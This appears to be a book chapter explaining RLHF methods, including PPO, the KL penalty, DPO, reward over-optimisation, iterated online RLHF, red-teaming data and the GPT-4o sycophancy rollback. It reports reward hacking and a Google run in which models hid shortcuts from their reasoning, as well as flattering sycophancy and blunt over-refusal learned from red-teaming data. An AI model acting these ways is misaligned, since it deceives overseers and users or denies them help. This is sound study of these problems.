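In supervised fine-tuning, every adjustment moves the model towards a contractor's exact words. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own answers, so it can learn to write better explanations than any contractor did. But it can only learn from answers it produces, so if it never writes a good explanation for a small child, training can't reinforce one.

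Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. PPO needs a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. For InstructGPT, this network started as a copy of the reward model. If answers to the moon-landing prompt usually net 1.2 and this one nets 1.5, its tokens become more probable. On a harder prompt where answers usually net −1, an answer that nets −0.5 also becomes more probable, because it's better than usual for that prompt.

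PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. Each update uses answers from a slightly earlier version of the policy, which are a poor guide to what a very different policy would write. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and gives no further credit once that ratio leaves a set range, commonly about 20% either way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe this as an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The penalty slows the policy's movement, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started.

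### The KL penalty

The KL penalty limits the total distance. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The log-probability ratio is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The log ratio is 0 if the answer is as probable as before, and 5 if it is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. If the answer has become less probable, the log ratio is negative and the answer earns a small bonus. The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so the program can apply the penalty token by token.

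The net reward is the reward model's score minus the ratio times a penalty weight, $\beta$. The table compares two made-up explanations of the moon landing, using $\beta = 0.02$.

| Answer | Reward | Ratio | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and gushing | 2.0 | 30 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Short and plain | 1.6 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The reward model scores the gushing answer higher, but training favours the plain one. A log ratio of 30 means that the policy has made the gushing answer about ten trillion times as probable as it was. If the answer is 60 tokens long, each token has become only about 1.65 times as probable on average. Training would favour the gushing answer if the weight were below 0.016.

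The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Averaging the log-probability ratio over the policy's own answers gives this divergence, which is never negative.

OpenAI added the penalty because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. For InstructGPT, contractors mostly compared answers from fine-tuned models, with only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The further the policy moves from the fine-tuned model, the less its answers resemble the ones contractors ranked.

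### InstructGPT's objective

Written out in full, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The average in the large brackets is of the net reward from the table above, taken over customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them.

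The term after the plus sign averages over passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining text. It is larger when the policy gives those passages a high probability, so it continues the original next-token prediction training alongside the reinforcement learning. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much this term counts. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions with $\gamma$ set to zero, though the name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with pretraining text.

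### The best possible policy

Leaving out the pretraining term, one can work out exactly which policy would maximise the objective. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The answer turns out to be the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

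The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change $\beta \log Z$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same formula with the penalty weight inverted.

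Under the best policy, every answer to a prompt has the same net reward, $\beta \log Z$. The gushing and plain answers have net rewards of 1.4 and 1.5, so this policy isn't optimal. Their rewards differ by 0.4, so their log ratios should differ by 0.4/0.02 = 20. They differ by 25, so training has raised the gushing answer's probability too much relative to the plain answer's and will now lower it.

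The formula can also be interpreted as updating a belief with evidence, an idea Gao and colleagues take from earlier work by Korbak and others. The starting model represents a prior belief about what a plausible answer looks like, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can raise it.

### Training on comparisons directly

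In 2023 Rafailov and others used this formula to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on the fact that any policy can be treated as the best policy for some reward. The formula then gives that reward as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry rule needs only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The loss for one comparison becomes

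$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This is the same loss that trains a reward model, except that the scores now come from the language model's own probabilities.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has given the short moon-landing answer a log ratio of 3 and the technical one a log ratio of −7. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives implied rewards of 0.3 and −0.7. The gap is 1, so the policy implies a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the short answer. If the contractor did prefer it, the training program widens the gap by making the short answer more probable relative to the technical one.

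DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it doesn't need a reward model or a value function, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. Its main disadvantage is that it trains only on answers already in the dataset. If the policy starts writing something new during training, PPO can score that text with the reward model, but DPO has no way to evaluate it.

### What each step added

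Contractors' ratings rose with every step, from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then to supervised fine-tuning and finally to reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT at these rates:

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

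The lower two figures are equal within their margins of error, so we can't conclude from them that fine-tuning beats prompting. That ranking comes from comparing each model with the fine-tuned one.

Contractors also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The smaller model surely contained less knowledge, but GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When an answer was supposed to use only information from a supplied text, as in a summary, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

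Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have given it an advantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that people had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were uneven. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of stereotypes. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic in the toxicity tests, but contractors liked its output least, possibly because it was very short or broken.

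Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

These results don't show whether reinforcement learning is the better use of contractors' time. The final model had learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts as well as from the demonstrations. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have had to train another model on additional demonstrations that took contractors as many hours as the rankings did.

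### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some things GPT-3 could do. Its scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions safely.

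Adding a pretraining term to the objective reduced InstructGPT's drops in performance on every test, and the model even overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without this term.

A larger KL penalty would have been a simpler fix, but it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model made little difference. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resemble a reading test, so the policy can lose that ability without increasing the penalty much. Training on pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

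### When higher scores make answers worse

The reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues mention that models trained for InstructGPT's tasks sometimes produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

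Measuring the effect with people would be expensive, because contractors would have to judge many answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the contractors with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a proxy, with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

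The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The table uses made-up values of 1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
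| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

With these values, answers are best at a distance of 2.7. At 7.4, the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and selects whichever of its $n$ answers the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed a slightly different curve, $d\,(a - bd)$. They chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it isn't just a convenient fit.

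Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is ordinary error in the proxy. The answer with the highest proxy score is probably good, but the proxy probably also overrated it. If the errors vary as much as real quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. This would make improvement slower than it looks, but wouldn't make answers worse. They think the decline comes from a second cause, unfamiliar text. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons, so the proxy learns that length is good. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, past the point where extra length helps.

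Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many different ones helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from training, perhaps because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

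More surprisingly, adding the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training earlier would. This suggests that the penalty prevents over-optimisation only by limiting optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The experiment probably understates the problem for real assistants. Contractors sometimes miss factual errors because they are rushed, or prefer an answer because it sounds confident, and the gold model does neither. Training an assistant on their choices can therefore go wrong even if the reward model predicts those choices perfectly. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that people wouldn't make.

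Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and others used GPT-4's preferences to measure the quality of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

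### How much more comparisons can buy

A developer who has paid for a set number of comparisons needs to know how far to let the policy move. To study this, Aouad and colleagues modeled the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so each tenfold increase in draws helps less than the one before.

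They proved that, in this simplified setting, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the developer isn't making full use of the comparisons. If it is much larger, the policy has room to exploit the reward model's errors. The divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

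To test the part about comparisons, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained small proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right, while a straight line explained only 57.1%. The same pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, which is encouraging because contractors often disagree.

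If the rule holds for human choices, collecting more of the same comparisons soon stops being worthwhile. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise the achievable gain by less than 3%, ignoring the fitted constants. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and no people took part. They leave tests with human preferences and real training to future work. All their comparisons also came from a fixed starting model, whereas many developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

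### Less varied answers

The formula for the best policy also implies that reinforcement learning will make answers more alike. Suppose the starting model explains the moon landing as a story half the time and as a list of facts the other half. Contractors slightly prefer the story, choosing it 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of a story by $e^{0.1/\beta}$:

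| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of stories under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |

With a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the contractors' split, but with a weight of 0.02, a preference too slight for most people to notice nearly eliminates the lists. Real training usually stops before reaching the best policy, so the effect would be smaller in practice, though the contractors' preference for familiar wording increases it. GX-Chen and others, cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), titled a 2026 conference paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

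In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-$n$ sampling on how varied the answers were and how well each method handled unfamiliar inputs. Models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than those trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and generalisation, and conclude that the right method depends on the application. For example, a tool for brainstorming names needs more variety than one for summarising contracts.

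Later work suggests that reinforcement learning isn't solely responsible for the loss of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety after each stage of training in a controlled series of models, treating next-token predictions and complete answers separately. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. A researcher who used only one measure could therefore attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

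A drop in variety also matters less when the lost answers were bad. GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing prompt with a list of other requests, and on another try it might have written something equally useless. A model that explains the moon landing every time produces less varied text, but someone who asks it ten times may still get more usable explanations. The loss is more serious when several good answers exist and the model keeps giving the same one.

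*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one attempt to restore variety, which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance. This gives more varied answers, but they fit people's preferences less well. Another method adds a reward for answers that differ from each other. Researchers have used it to generate more varied attacks when testing models for harmful behaviour.

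A base model is often well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are good estimates of how likely something is to be true. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that RLHF can also damage this calibration by concentrating probability on the answers that were already most likely. The formula suggests why, since it multiplies each probability by a factor for reward, and the resulting probabilities reflect preference rather than prediction alone.

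### When training puts pressure on the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts. A model takes a shortcut, or reward hacks, when it gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In October 2026 Google reported what happened when training put direct pressure on this reasoning.

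The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

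If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model had improved greatly, even though it was cheating more.

If training penalises signs of shortcuts in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by either not taking the shortcut or not mentioning it, and training reinforces whichever scores better. Not mentioning it usually scores better, because the model still gets the reward the shortcut earns. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scoring ignored the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused them to drop in the first.

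## Repeated rounds of live conversation with the model

As reinforcement learning changes the answers a language model writes, its reward model has to score answers less and less like those in the contractor comparisons it learned from. Developers therefore take the improved model back to contractors, collect new comparisons and train again.

### Why comparisons go stale

Suppose the first comparisons for the moon-landing prompt came from a weak model. Contractors mostly chose between an answer a small child could follow and one full of technical terms, so the reward model learned to score short words highly. After reinforcement learning, nearly every answer uses short words. Contractors would now choose on other grounds, such as whether the answer explains why people went to the moon, but the reward model was trained on few such choices.

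Bai and colleagues tested how long a reward model stays reliable as the policy improves. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the reward models. The two reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training scored the policy's answers higher than the other did. Since the other reward model had no influence on the policy, the gap suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the one it trained against. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, and they probably shared some because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers.

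Bai and colleagues think the main cause was a shortage of very good answers in the data. A better policy can supply them.

### One round of the loop

Anthropic's researchers call their method iterated online RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the best policy possible with the comparisons collected so far.
2. Let contractors talk to it and choose between two answers at every turn.
3. Add their choices to the older comparisons and train a new reward model on everything.
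4. Train a new policy against that reward model, and begin again.

Anthropic trained new models in every round instead of continuously updating a single model, which is what "online" training usually means. One policy's bad behavior could therefore carry over to the next only through the data.

Reinforcement learning also makes answers less varied, and a contractor's choice between two nearly identical answers provides little information. Anthropic partly solved this problem by deploying several policies at once, from different rounds and points in training. The crowdworkers' choices also showed which policy they liked best.

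### Anthropic's conversations with crowdworkers

As in Askell and colleagues' earlier chat interface, a crowdworker typed a request and saw two answers, sometimes from different models. The crowdworker picked the more helpful and honest answer, which became part of the conversation, and then replied to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The crowdworkers could follow up on what the model had just written by objecting to a mistake or asking about an unclear sentence, and the model had to respond. Prompts written in advance can't test how well it handles such follow-ups, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will get wrong. By contrast, when OpenAI's trainers wrote both sides of a conversation for ChatGPT, they knew what the assistant would say next.

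Anthropic collected comparisons from three kinds of model, all with 52 billion parameters in nearly every case:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Original model, with a reward model picking the best of usually 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

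Anthropic had trained the original model to behave as if its prompt always contained a set of example conversations with a helpful assistant. At four comparisons per conversation, the 22,000 comparisons in the last row come from about 5,500 conversations, or 1,100 a week.

The crowdworkers' conversations also supplied 137,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. To get more, the researchers showed a language model about ten good prompts at a time and had it write others like them, which added 369,000. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds.

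### Whether the newer comparisons helped

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained on all three sets to models trained without the weekly updates. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings, and their reward model could process longer conversations.

Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the original model and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained both only for helpfulness, with the same amount of data and the same settings. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose training included the newer data.

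This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful, but it doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed. A third of the mixed data came from best-of-16 sampling, which requires no reinforcement learning and could account for much of the gain. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own comparisons, and the crowdworkers probably became more skilled during the project, so the newer data may have had better prompts and more careful choices. A cleaner test would train one policy on comparisons of the old models' answers and another on comparisons of the new models' answers, with the same people making both sets of comparisons during the same weeks.

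The newer choices were harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of choices between the original model's answers, 70% between best-of-16 answers, and 67% between answers from the RLHF models. Each round therefore gives the reward model comparisons that are more relevant but harder to learn from.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which the assistant gave high-quality answers. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of Anthropic's final helpful and harmless model to the writers' answers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks, and nobody was trying to make the model fail. Even so, the result supports the idea that training on comparisons can lead a model to give better answers than the people who might have written its demonstrations.

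### Why red-teaming data taught blunt refusals

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by red-teaming. Crowdworkers tried to get the model to produce abusive language or help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn they chose the *more* harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. The researchers warned the crowdworkers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to helpfulness tasks.

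For training, the answer a red-teamer rejected counted as the better one. This produces different data from having people choose the better answer, because the conversation continues from whichever answer is chosen. If one answer refuses a harmful request and the other partly complies, the red-teamer picks the second, and both answers at the next turn follow on from it. Later comparisons therefore tend to be between a bad answer and a worse one. The reward model learns what to avoid, but it gets hardly any examples of a good reply to someone who keeps pressing for something harmful.

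A flat refusal is better than nearly everything in such data. The policy can earn a very high harmlessness score by writing "I can't answer that", and little in the data teaches the reward model that a thoughtful refusal is better than a curt one. Answering a request well takes much more skill than refusing it. Bai and colleagues found that a policy's harmlessness score had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the data while its helpfulness score was still ordinary. Early in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure.

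The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they recommended that others have people choose the better answer in every conversation. However, in early trials, crowdworkers who had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and made errors.

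Helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict even with better data. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of data can learn which aim matters for which request, and larger models did this better.

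Meta's researchers dealt with the conflict by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, they used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In a test, this threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Annotators collecting Meta's safety data did not have to favour the more harmful answer, and the researchers discarded any comparison in which someone had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. In 35% of the remaining comparisons, both answers were unsafe. As with much of Anthropic's red-teaming data, even the preferred answer in these comparisons is a bad example.

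### Sparrow's specific rules

In 2022 Glaese and others at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human, rather than leaving "harmful" to people's intuition. Participants received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. In separate conversations, participants chose the answer they liked best from several options.

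The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the judgements about rules. The rule model took a conversation and the text of a rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. The researchers used both models to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When participants tried to trick the finished Sparrow, it broke the rules 8% of the time, about a third as often as the chatbot it started from.

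A judgement about a particular rule is more specific than a choice between two answers. If a red-teamer at Anthropic rejects an answer, the developer doesn't know whether it was less insulting, less dangerous or just less relevant than the other one. A judgement such as "Sparrow claimed to be human" identifies the fault. It also applies to a single answer, so nobody has to choose between two bad ones. But participants only look for faults on the list of rules, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers could record a kind of harm that no researcher had thought of.

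### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta asked for fairly simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

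As the model improved, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs as near-ties and judged fewer answers significantly better. Near-ties are hard to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the significantly better pairs but only 54.7% of the near-ties, barely above chance.

The number of votes needed could rise quickly as preferences become more evenly split. If 80% of people prefer one answer, about 11 votes are typically enough to put the majority outside the usual margin of error, compared with nearly 400 if 55% prefer it. A reward model doesn't need that many votes on every pair because it can combine evidence from similar ones, but later rounds still need more choices to provide the same amount of information.

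Repeated rounds can also make a model lose skills. Meta trained five successive versions of a model with RLHF. For the early versions, its researchers generated many answers to each prompt, picked the best with the reward model and fine-tuned the next version on those. The third version was fine-tuned only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers say that adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely solved the problem, but they give no figures.

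Progress was hard to measure because the reward models had helped to train the policy. By their scores, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version on. GPT-4, which was a less biased judge, also favoured the latest version, but by a smaller margin. Human comparisons of the largest Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on helpfulness were close to a draw, with Llama 2-Chat winning 36% of the time, tying 31.5% and losing about 32.5%.

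The conversations in Meta's data averaged only about four turns, which may be too short to expose some faults. If a user opened by asking the model to play a public figure, early versions followed the instruction at the second turn, but only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. To fix this, Meta's researchers created artificial conversations. They attached the instruction to every user message, had the model generate replies, and then removed the instruction from all but the first message before training on the result. In their tests, the model followed the instruction for 20 turns after this training.

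### Edited answers in Llama 3

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, it collected new comparisons, fine-tuned the model on good answers and then applied DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. Annotators again chose between answers from two models and marked how strongly they preferred one. They could then edit the preferred answer or tell the model how to improve it.

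An edit turns one comparison into a ranking of three answers, with the edited answer first and the rejected one last. This is particularly useful when the original two are nearly tied. If both explanations of a tax rule omit the same exception, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about it, but adding the exception to one creates a clear difference. Editing also takes less work than writing a demonstration. But the annotator has to know about the exception, so editing, like writing a demonstration, depends more on the annotator's knowledge than comparing answers does.

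Meta trained on pairs with a clear preference and discarded near-ties. This keeps the model from fitting near-random choices, but it may also leave out some real, fine distinctions between good answers.

### Ratings from users

Every chat with a finished product is also a live conversation with the model, and the developer pays no extra wages for it. ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers.

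Users know what they wanted, which gives them an advantage over any contractor. A contractor can judge whether an email to a landlord is polite, but only the sender can tell whether it makes the right complaint. But users have no instructions to follow, needn't check anything, and rate only when they feel like it. A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, so it doesn't show whether another would have been better. Users may also reward agreement even more than contractors do, since the answers are about the users' own ideas and decisions.

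### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes intended to improve the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

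Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination if they push in the same direction. In this made-up example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.3 to the flattering answer's reward:

| Version | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.5 |
| With the first change | 0.2 |
| With the second change | 0.2 |
| With both | −0.1 |

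The frank answer wins when OpenAI tests either change alone, and the flattering answer wins only when the two are combined. Reinforcement learning can then greatly enlarge this small difference, as with the slight preference for stories over lists.

The update did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

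The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same sort of evidence as the new reward signal. Training had made answers more likely to earn a thumbs-up, so a test that counted thumbs-ups would favour the new model. Adding more users to the test would have made the result look more certain without removing this bias.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said on Tuesday, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT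 changes over time.

After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over behavioural faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and explain even small updates publicly.

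OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. Its account still gives a plausible reason why user ratings should not replace judgements by people who have a standard to apply.

### Contractors who read real conversations

OpenAI also has contractors judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that the company was hiring hundreds of people to read users' prompts, sometimes in whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

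The contractors check whether ChatGPT answered the prompt and look for faults such as condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". The contractors don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. One contractor said that the work was "very rote" and paid more than $50 an hour, and that the instructions often changed and contradicted each other.

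This arrangement combines real prompts with judges who have instructions. Contractors are probably better than users at noticing sycophancy, because they have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else. They are worse at telling whether the answer solved the user's problem. OpenAI shows them a summary of the user's memories, which can include hobbies, earlier uses of ChatGPT and possibly a location, while InstructGPT's contractors saw only the prompt. The extra context should help contractors judge an answer, but it also reveals more about the user.

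Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before they see a conversation. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review for users who opt in, and that it removes account identifiers first.

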